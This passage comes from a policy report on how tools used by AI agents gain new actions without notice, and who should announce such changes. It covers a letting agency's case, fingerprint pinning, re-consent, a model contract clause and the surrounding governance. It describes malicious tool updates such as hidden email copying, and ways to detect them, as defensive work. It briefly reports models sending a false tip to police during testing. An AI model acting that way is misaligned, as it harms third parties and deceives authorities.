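| Tool provider | yes, before release | rarely | yes, if customers have accounts |
| Operator | only after comparing or being told | yes | it is the operator |
| Directory | only for listed tools, and only if told or scanning | partly | often |
| Model developer | not in any useful form | rarely | yes, if the operator is its customer |

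The *tool provider* knows best what has changed, including changes that leave the tool definition untouched. It rarely knows how each customer uses its agent, so a duty to explain the effect on every agent would be expensive and probably impossible to meet. But it can explain the tool's new capabilities.

If the change comes from another company's service that the tool relies on, that company should tell the tool's provider, which can then inform its customers.

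The operator has the most control over the consequences because it can narrow the credential, block the new action or stop using the tool. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to relevant information, authority to act and procedures to follow. The letting agency had the power and the authority but lacked information about the change, so making it responsible for giving notice would not have helped.

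Software could make the operator's checks much cheaper. Suppose the maker of an agent client spends 20,000 euros on a feature that compares tool lists. If 1,000 operators each receive 100 tool updates a year, the feature costs 20 cents per comparison in its first year, compared with the 50 euros assumed for a manual check. But it would detect only changed definitions, such as the addition of "issue refund", so it would miss the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

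A *directory* deals with both providers and customers, so it can pass a notice to customers who would never read the provider's website. It can also look for changes itself, as OpenAI does with its scans. But it can check only the tools it lists, and an operator can connect many tools by entering their addresses directly. A directory may also know which customers have connected a tool without knowing what their credentials permit. It is therefore useful as a second source of notice but a poor choice as the only one.

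The *model developer* is the weakest candidate. It has no practical way to compare its customers' tool lists, and if an operator runs an open model on its own machines, the developer never receives them. The developer should announce changes to its own models, which can also alter how an agent uses its tools. If it runs a directory or makes the client software, it can give notice in that role.

A hostile provider will not announce its attack, even if the law requires notice. A notice duty still helps a little if honest providers comply, because an unannounced change then becomes a reason for suspicion. To protect themselves against hostile providers, operators need checks that don't depend on the provider's honesty.

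Unpaid tool authors often cannot identify their users, and penalties might persuade some of them to stop publishing. It would be reasonable to ask them for accurate release notes, which take almost no effort to write, and to place the enforceable duty to give notice on any company that packages or hosts their tools commercially.

### A chain of duties

No single party can both describe the change and decide what it means for a particular agent. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that, in AI supply chains generally, placing the full burden on one party makes it liable for matters beyond its knowledge and control. They would keep the business that uses the AI as the main responsible party and give others duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

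*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes that responsibility reflect each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. This suggests that responsibility for a silent expansion falls on the provider, which controls the tool's interface, and the operator, which controls the agent's permissions.

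A chain for the letting agency could work as follows:

1. The tool provider tells its customers and any directory that lists the tool what the new version can do.
2. The directory passes the notice to customers who connected the tool through it.
3. The agency decides whether its agent should have the new actions and adjusts the credential.

If the agency had bought a finished agent, the seller would also have to pass on the notice or decide for its customers.

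The main danger is that a message gets lost on the way. If three parties must each pass it on, and each does so 90 per cent of the time, only about 73 per cent of messages arrive. A second route reduces this risk. Suppose a direct message from the provider reaches the agency 90 per cent of the time, and a message through the directory, which needs two such steps, arrives 81 per cent of the time. If the two routes fail independently, at least one message arrives in about 98 per cent of cases. A provider that has its customers' addresses should therefore write to them directly, even if a directory also informs them.

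Each party in a chain may also be tempted to blame the next. The provider might claim that the directory should have forwarded its message, and the directory might reply that the agency should have checked the tool. Lawmakers can limit this by giving each party a task it can complete and prove by itself. The provider would have to show that it sent an accurate notice, and the agency would have to show that it acted on the notice it received.

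Customers should also report unannounced changes to the provider. If one customer discovers an unannounced refund action before its agent uses it, a report could protect the other 999. The Cyber Resilience Act already lets anyone voluntarily report a near miss that could have become a security incident, and it provides that the report does not in itself increase the reporter's liability. A similar rule for unannounced actions would remove one reason not to report them.

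### What recent governance proposals require

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses changed tools most directly. It recommends that organisations deploying agents define events that trigger a review, and names "tool modifications" as one. It also recommends matching the depth of the review to the risk of the change.

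This guidance is for the operator. IMDA includes tool providers in its diagram of the supply chain, but its advice on managing changes does not explain how an operator would learn that a tool had changed. The letting agency could have adopted the recommended review process and still had no reason to start a review.

IMDA partly fills the gap by advising organisations to clarify obligations in their contracts with outside parties, including the hosts of MCP servers. It suggests provisions on security, performance and data protection, and an operator could add one requiring advance notice of new actions. If a supplier offers too little transparency or control, IMDA suggests considering another product or giving the agent less access, which an operator can do without the supplier's cooperation.

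One of IMDA's case studies describes a cautious version of this approach. When Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding agents in October 2025, it did not let them use MCP servers. It later tested a system that connects them only to approved servers. This limits how many tools can change unexpectedly, but an approved server can still gain a new action.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require certain online platforms to admit authorised AI agents on the same terms as human users. The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, protect users' data, follow users' instructions and keep auditable records. The firm notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

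Neither the law firm's analysis nor *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, mentions a duty to announce new actions. The bill might even make silent expansion more common. If a shopping platform adds a "sell my belongings" function for its human users, it may have to offer the same function to their agents. Unless a user originally limited the agent's permission to buying, the agent could gain the ability to sell without the user making a new decision to allow it.

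The bill could also help prevent this by directing NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for consent that is limited in scope and that users can verify and revoke. If a standard included a record of the actions a user had approved, a platform could refuse any others until the user agreed to them.

NIST began separate work on agents in early 2026 by asking for public comments on their security and on how to identify and authorise them. A request for comments creates no duty for a tool provider. Any resulting standard would normally be voluntary, although a contract or a later law could make it binding.

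In November 2023, before agents became common, the British and American cybersecurity agencies and their partners in other countries issued joint guidelines advising AI providers to treat major updates like new versions. The guidelines also advised providers to help users evaluate changes to a model, for example by offering early access and keeping separate versions available. Applied to tool updates, the same approach would have allowed the letting agency to examine the refund action before its agent could use it. But the guidelines are voluntary, and this advice concerns AI systems and models rather than the ordinary tools that agents call.

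The White House has focused on the response after something goes wrong. On 9 October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents involving their models and fix any harm, Stanciuc reports. The group warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing.

Prompt incident reports could stop a second letting agency from losing money in the same way, but they would come too late to prevent the first loss. The demand for such reports is also directed at AI firms, and the company that makes a document tool may not develop AI at all. An AI firm could comply fully without asking whether a tool provider had announced its update.

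Many countries do not yet have a stable system even for reporting incidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The same was true of arrangements for restricting AI systems' permissions and for supply chain security, both relevant when a tool changes.

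Researchers have not settled the question either. Jenkins and colleagues report on a workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where 30 experts discussed the security and privacy of AI agents. The resulting research agenda includes working out how oversight duties should change when someone updates an agent or connects it to new tools. The letting agency's case fits neither situation, because the provider changed a tool that was already connected.

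## Writing a notice duty that works

A duty to announce changes can be written into the tool provider's contract, a directory's rules or a statute. In each case the drafter must decide which changes count, what the notice contains, when and to whom it goes, what happens if nobody answers, and what the penalty is for a breach. Google's Chrome browser and the software platform GitHub already require approval before an outside program gains wider permissions, so a drafter can learn from their rules.

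### How Chrome and GitHub handle wider permissions

Chrome extensions, small programs that add functions to the browser, normally update themselves. According to Chrome's *Permission warning guidelines*, when an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. Some permissions don't trigger a warning.

This check can catch honest mistakes. In *1Password Beta Chrome Extension requires new permissions?*, EnerJi asked about an unexpected warning, and the password manager's maker replied that it had accidentally left a permission for an unfinished feature in a test version. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, Idrees (2025) insisted that the update had asked for nothing new, but someone pointed out in reply that it had added a web address to those where the extension could run. Developers can misdescribe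 their own updates without meaning to, so a notice duty should not rely only on the provider's account.

GitHub stores software projects and lets outside developers offer apps that work on them. When a developer adds permissions affecting an organisation's projects, GitHub emails the organisation's owners, and the new permissions take effect only once the organisation approves them. The developer can add a note explaining the reason but does not have to. Removing a permission takes effect immediately. Large companies can also own apps, and a company-level owner can usually widen such an app's permissions across the whole company at once.

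Neither system would have stopped the letting agency's refunds, because both react only to new permissions, and the agency's credential already allowed payments. A reply to Lobanov (2025), in *Extension new permissions*, confirms that Chrome does not ask again if the user has already consented to a broader permission. This gives developers a reason to request broad permissions at the start. A notice duty for agent tools therefore has to cover new actions even when an old credential permits them.

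### Which changes should trigger the duty

The broadest duty would require the provider to give notice of every change. The provider could not then argue that a change was too small to mention, and software could send the notices automatically. But customers would get a notice for every corrected spelling mistake and might stop opening the notices.

Many software companies highlight *breaking changes*, which stop existing calls from working. EDITED's *Versioning & breaking changes*, for example, describes an MCP tool that the company updates continuously. Every change that affects callers goes into a dated changelog, but only breaking changes get a warning flag. The letting agency's update broke nothing, so under this system it would have appeared in the changelog without a flag.

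A third option is to require notice of "material" or "significant" changes. Chrome uses a similar threshold, disabling an extension only if the new permissions have a "non-trivial impact" on what it can do, according to a reply to Flo (2023) in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*. Chrome can apply that standard consistently because the test is built into its own software. In a contract, the provider would decide which changes qualify, and it might honestly regard a refund action as a minor convenience.

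It is better to list the changes that increase an agent's reach:

- a new action
- a new or wider input that carries authority, such as one that decides where data or money goes
- a wider scope for an existing action
- a new host, or a new company that receives the customer's data
- a change in what an existing action does with data or money, even if its definition stays the same

Limiting the list to new actions that write, delete, send or pay would reduce the number of notices but miss some serious changes. A tool that gains the ability to read bank statements may expose tenants to more harm than one that gains the ability to rename files, especially if the agent can also send email.

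### Pinning a tool by its fingerprint

Most of these triggers are visible in the tool definition, so software can detect them using a *fingerprint* (also called a hash or digest), a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines a tool fingerprint as a hash of the tool's description and input list.

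To pin tool definitions by fingerprint, the operator's software calculates and saves each definition's fingerprint on the day of approval. It recalculates the fingerprint whenever the server sends the definition again, and holds the new definition back if the fingerprints differ. The free program mcpseal does this by saving the fingerprints in a file and running between the client and the server, where it blocks a changed definition before the client receives it.

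The fingerprint has to cover the tool's whole definition, because a provider can change the parts that the approval window leaves out. In a small test for the personal project *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1 found that a fingerprint of only what the window had shown caught one of eight changes.

Both calculations must also treat the text the same way. When Bharti first compared a scanner's saved fingerprints with the registry, 781 seemed out of date, but 34 of these were false alarms because one program had removed spaces and the other had not. The July revision of MCP helps a little by recommending that servers list their tools in the same order each time (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The recommendation is meant to let clients reuse saved lists, but it also prevents reordering from changing the fingerprint of a whole list.

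A fingerprint shows only that something changed. Software needs both the old and new definitions to identify the change. It can then produce a *machine-readable comparison*, a file that lists every added, removed or altered action and input in a fixed format. The operator's software can sort these changes automatically, logging a reworded description but sending a new payment action to a person.

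### Re-consent before the change takes effect

Re-consent means that a person has to approve the wider reach before the agent can use it. In the notation used earlier, *T* is the set of actions the tool offers and *C* the set the credential permits. Re-consent adds a third set, *A*, the actions that someone at the operator has approved. The agent's reach becomes

*T* ∩ *C* ∩ *A*.

When an update expands *T* to *T′*, the agent cannot use the new actions because they are not in *A*, even if *C* has covered them for years. The record of approved actions has to contain their full definitions, not just their names, or a provider could widen an approved action by adding an input.

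The provider can enforce this by giving each customer a switch for every new action, or by placing the action under a new scope that the old credential lacks. The contract should then require a person to approve the wider credential, because MCP does not guarantee human approval.

An operator can also enforce re-consent itself. MintMCP's *Tool change notifications* describes a commercial gateway, a program that sits between agents and their hosted tools. It compares each new tool list with the previous one, sends a Slack alert, and shows the differences. The administrator chooses whether new tools work immediately or stay off until someone enables them. MintMCP recommends the second setting for any tool that a third party runs. Under the first setting, acknowledging a change only creates a record, because the agent already has the new tool.

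### What the notice should contain

A notice such as "We've improved our document tools" would satisfy a badly drafted clause and tell the letting agency nothing. The drafter should require the provider to state:

- what the tool will newly be able to do, in words that a non-specialist understands
- whether the customer's present credential already permits it
- whether anyone can undo the action
- when the change takes effect, and what happens if the customer does nothing
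- how to refuse it

The second item is the most useful and the one providers are most likely to leave out. A provider that cannot see its customers' credentials could instead name the scopes that would allow the new action, so customers can check their own credentials.

Overly broad wording causes trouble too. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes wanting an extension to open two pop-up windows. The only suitable permission came with a warning that also mentioned cookies, location, microphone and camera. Users reacted to the warning, which described far more than the extension would do. Maddock suggests that Chrome show users the reasons that developers must already submit to its store. A provider could abuse such an explanation, so it should accompany the factual description, not replace it.

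The provider should attach the machine-readable comparison and the old and new fingerprints so that the operator can confirm that the notice matches the tool it receives.

### When to send it, and to whom

The right notice period depends on whether the new action starts working without the customer's approval. If it does, the period has to be longer than customers take to read the notice and respond. A small business that checks such messages once a week could need seven days to see the notice and another week to act, which suggests a period of at least 14 days. If the action stays off until someone approves it, a customer who reads the notice late only has to wait longer to use the new function, so the provider could announce it on the day of release.

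Withdrawing an old version is different because the customer may have to rebuild something. Under the policy adopted in July, the MCP project waits at least twelve months after announcing a feature's retirement before removing it from the standard. Tool providers may give less notice. GitLab's *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* describes a plan to support only the current version of a tool and the one before it.

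GitHub's practice of writing to every owner of an organisation is safer than writing to one person, who may be on holiday or have left the company. A clause should name two contacts, at least one of them a shared mailbox, and make the customer responsible for keeping them current. If a message to one bounces, the provider should have to try the other. Automatic signals can fail too. A client may ignore the signal that a tool list has changed, which a commenter in the forum thread *MCP* calls a "conformance gap". The customer is affected whichever program is at fault, so an automatic signal should only supplement a message to a person.

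### What happens if nobody answers

| Result of silence | Example | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change takes effect | MintMCP's "enable by default" setting | customers get new functions without any work | an unread notice protects nobody |
| The tool continues without the change | GitHub | an unread notice does no harm | the provider has to support both groups of customers |
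| The tool stops working | Chrome | the customer is likely to notice | the customer loses functions it had already approved |

Chrome's approach can lose a developer many users. Maddock's extension lost 50,000 in a few days, compared with about 700 on an ordinary day, although Maddock thinks many of them had not used it for some time. Maddock reversed the change and made the permission optional, so the extension would ask for it only when needed. Users benefited, but when a letting agency's document tool suddenly stops, employees may approve anything to get it working again.

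GitHub's approach suits agents better. If nobody approves a request for new permissions, GitHub lets the app keep its current ones, though the app may not work as expected. Under this approach, the letting agency's tool could have kept reading documents indefinitely. The provider would have only a little extra work, since it can run the same new version for everyone and switch off the refund action for customers who haven't approved it.

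When the host changes, the provider may be unable to keep the old arrangement going. In that case, the clause should give the customer enough time to leave and a refund of any prepaid fees.

### Urgent security fixes

If every update needed approval, customers would stay exposed to known weaknesses while they decided. Most fixes don't expand an agent's reach, so a duty limited to updates that do doesn't apply to them. The provider can install these fixes immediately and describe them afterwards.

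The difficult case is a fix that increases reach, such as a move to a new host because attackers control the old one. MCP's own rules for urgent cases are too slow to copy. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the project can remove a feature early only if it poses an active security risk and the project has published a warning, and even then only after 90 days. That wait is reasonable for a standard that thousands of programs depend on, but too long for a single tool under attack.

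A workable exception would let the provider act first if it notifies customers within 24 hours, explains the weakness, and adds no more reach than the fix needs. The last condition would prevent a provider from including a refund action in a security release without asking anyone.

Operators can create the opposite problem by staying on old versions and missing security fixes. *Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) found that people often avoid updates, including security updates, after a bad experience with an earlier one, and that unexpected new features were one of the reasons. An operator surprised by a new refund action may likewise pin every tool to its current version. Providers should therefore have to keep supplying security fixes for a stated time to customers who refuse a new action. This takes little extra work where the provider switches actions on and off for each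 customer.

### Changes that a fingerprint misses

Pinning cannot detect new behaviour, such as postmark-mcp's hidden copying of emails, when the tool's definition stays the same. The notice duty should cover these changes because an honest provider knows about them, but the operator needs another way to check.

*ProbeID* proposes recording a tool's responses to up to 512 test calls on the day of approval and later repeating some or all of them. The researchers tried this on an agent with 16 tasks after replacing some of its tools with versions that gave altered answers. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour.

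The method has two limits that matter for the letting agency. Test calls have to be harmless, so nobody could use them to try out refunds on a live account. They also show only what the tool sends back, so they would have missed postmark-mcp's hidden copies. For an installed package, the operator can pin a fingerprint of the code as well as the definition, which would have flagged that update. For a hosted tool, the operator has no code to check and has to rely on what the provider tells it.

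### What should follow from a breach

Ordinary damages are a weak sanction. The agency would have to prove that it would have read the notice and refused the refund action, and the provider's liability cap might limit the payment. A clause can address both problems by presuming that the customer would have refused unless the provider proves otherwise, and by exempting unannounced changes from the cap. A small provider might not survive an unlimited claim, so a higher separate cap backed by insurance is a sensible compromise.

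Most breaches will harm nobody, because no agent will use the new action. Providers will still have a reason to comply if a breach gives customers the right to end the contract or a fixed credit of perhaps one month's fees. The credit has to be a fair estimate of the customer's trouble, since American courts do not enforce contractual penalties.

A directory can enforce its rules by holding back the new action or removing the tool. This is quick and needs no lawsuit, but it affects every customer, including those who wanted the change. A statute can go further, because in the EU breaching it could trigger the presumption of a defect, which would help the tenants as well as the agency.

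Complying should also benefit the provider. If the provider sent an accurate notice and kept the action off until the agency's administrator turned it on, the agency should not be able to complain that it wasn't warned.

### How many notices an operator would receive

Bharti's study of the official registry allows a rough estimate. Over the last 30 days of observation, descriptions changed at a rate of 2.04 per 1,000 entries a day. For an operator with 40 tools, each with its own entry, that gives

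40 × 0.00204 × 365 ≈ 30 notices a year.

At ten minutes each, the operator would spend about five hours a year on them. But this rate concerns the registry's short catalogue descriptions, and the tool definitions may change more or less often. Other counts give very different results:

| What triggers a notice | Expected number a year for 40 tools |
|---|---|
| A new registry description, for tools about ten weeks old | 10 |
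| A new registry description, average for the whole registry | 30 |
| Any change to the registry entry | 214 |
| A new action, at the pace Ameur and colleagues observed | 530 actions, in fewer releases |

The first row uses Bharti's rate for servers in their tenth week, which was 0.7 description changes per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 7 in their first week. The last row projects from the 907 actions that providers added to 39 packages over 21 months. Those packages were official or widely downloaded, so their developers were probably more active than most. One release can add many actions, which a single notice could cover.

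The actual number of notices also depends on which changes trigger one. A rule limited to gains in reach would exclude most rewording and so lower the number. Hosted tools can change without any edit to the registry, which would raise it. Notices would also be unevenly spread, since a minority of servers accounts for most changes. An operator with 40 tools that rarely change might receive almost no notices for months.

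Unsorted alerts would bury the important ones. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* warns that most fingerprint alerts come from routine version updates that reword a few descriptions. MintMCP sends only one alert per channel when it detects the same change repeatedly. It would be better to require approval for updates that expand an agent's reach and put all other changes in a changelog that nobody has to read.

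Bharti recommends a recheck whenever a fingerprint changes, plus a regular sweep of everything, rather than watching only the tools that changed most in the past. In Bharti's test on registry descriptions, rechecking the 5 per cent of servers with the most earlier changes caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and the ranking left out new servers altogether. For 40 tools, a weekly sweep means 40 automatic comparisons.

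### Whether people read notices

Research on consumers is discouraging, because few of them read or understood what they were agreeing to. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing a phone app, and that only 3 per cent of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), which used tracking data on visitors to online software shops, found that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement.

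These studies concern private individuals choosing cheap or free products. An administrator whose job includes approving tools has more reason to read notices, but may also receive far more of them. Users of coding agents approve most prompts. Maddock's loss of users suggests that people do respond when a prompt interrupts them, although they may have removed the extension without understanding the warning.

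The evidence supports a rule that protects even people who don't read notices. If new actions stay off by default, the letting agency only misses a feature by ignoring a notice, but it could lose 360,000 euros if those actions switch on after 14 days.

### How far MCP has adopted the researchers' recommendations

Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions by version, treat a new host as a breaking release that needs fresh consent, and publish a machine-readable comparison of versions. Until the registry does this, Kraishan advises clients to pin the host and package fingerprint they first accept and to alert the user if either changes.

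| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Record tool definitions by version | not adopted |
| Require re-consent for a new host | no rule in MCP |
| Publish a comparison of versions | only in separate products such as MintMCP |
| Pin tools in the client | left to each client's maker |
| Recheck when a fingerprint changes | Bharti's own scanner since July 2026, but not an MCP rule |

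The registry provides part of what a notice duty needs. Under Model Context Protocol's published rules, a provider cannot change a version's entry after publication and must give each new version a unique label. But the entries contain no tool definitions, and the registry is still a preview whose data the project may reset. A related draft for "server cards", short public descriptions of hosted servers, would not supply those definitions either. *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* (dsp-ant, 2026) explains that the cards deliberately omit tool lists, which clients would continue to fetch from the running server.

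Proposal SEP-1766 would require Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers to publish a fingerprint for every tool. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), it was still open on 1 May. The July revision of the protocol did not include it, and the changes listed by November for the next version include nothing on pinning or re-approval. Even if MCP adopted the proposal, a hostile server could publish a correct fingerprint of a harmful definition, so clients would still have to compare each fingerprint with that of the definition they approved.

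The Model Context Protocol project has at least recognised the problem. It set up a security group in June, and its *Security Charter* listed the meaning of a tool-list change after approval as an open topic with no assigned lead. The November copy of the charter still has the group considering whether such changes are a matter of versioning, re-approval or security. The answer affects who has to act, because versioning is mainly the provider's task, re-approval involves the operator, and a security event may call for an immediate block.

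New versions of the Model Context Protocol standard are now due on the last Tuesday of March and September, so the next scheduled opportunity to add a re-approval rule is 30 March 2027. Until then, operators that want one have to put it in their contracts or their own software.

### A model clause and notice for the letting agency

The following clause is a starting point that a lawyer would have to fit to the governing law. It binds only the provider and the agency, so it gives the tenants no claim of their own unless the parties add one.

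> 1. The Provider will keep each of these changes switched off for the Customer until a person named by the Customer approves it: (a) a new action; (b) a new or wider input that determines what the tool acts on, where data or money goes, on whose behalf the tool acts or how it runs; (c) a wider scope; (d) a new host or recipient of data; (e) a new use of data or money by an existing action. Permissions in an existing credential do not count as approval.
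> 2. The Provider will send both of the Customer's contacts a plain description of the change and a machine-readable comparison of the old and new definitions at least 14 days before release.
> 3. No reply counts as refusal. If the Customer refuses a change, the Provider will continue the service without it and supply security fixes for at least 12 months. If the Provider cannot keep an old host running, the Customer may end the contract without charge and recover prepaid fees.
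> 4. The Provider may make an urgent security fix without approval if it notifies the Customer within 24 hours and adds no more reach than the fix requires.
> 5. If the Provider breaches this clause, a separate cap of [amount] replaces the general liability cap for the resulting loss. The parties presume that the Customer would have refused the change.
> 6. The Customer will keep two working contacts and is responsible for changes it approves after an accurate notice.

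A notice under this clause could fit on one screen:

> Subject: Your document tool will soon be able to delete files and pay refunds. Both actions stay off unless you approve them.
>
> Today the tool can read tenants' documents and your deposit account. On 1 March we will add two actions. "Delete files" removes documents, and we cannot restore them. "Issue refund" pays any amount from the deposit account to any account number your agent supplies. Your current credential already permits both actions, so we recommend replacing it with a read-only one if you do not need them. To use either action, your administrator must switch it on in the customer portal. If you do nothing, the tool will keep working as it does now and you will still receive security fixes. The host, data recipients and existing actions stay the same. We attach a comparison of the two versions and their fingerprints.
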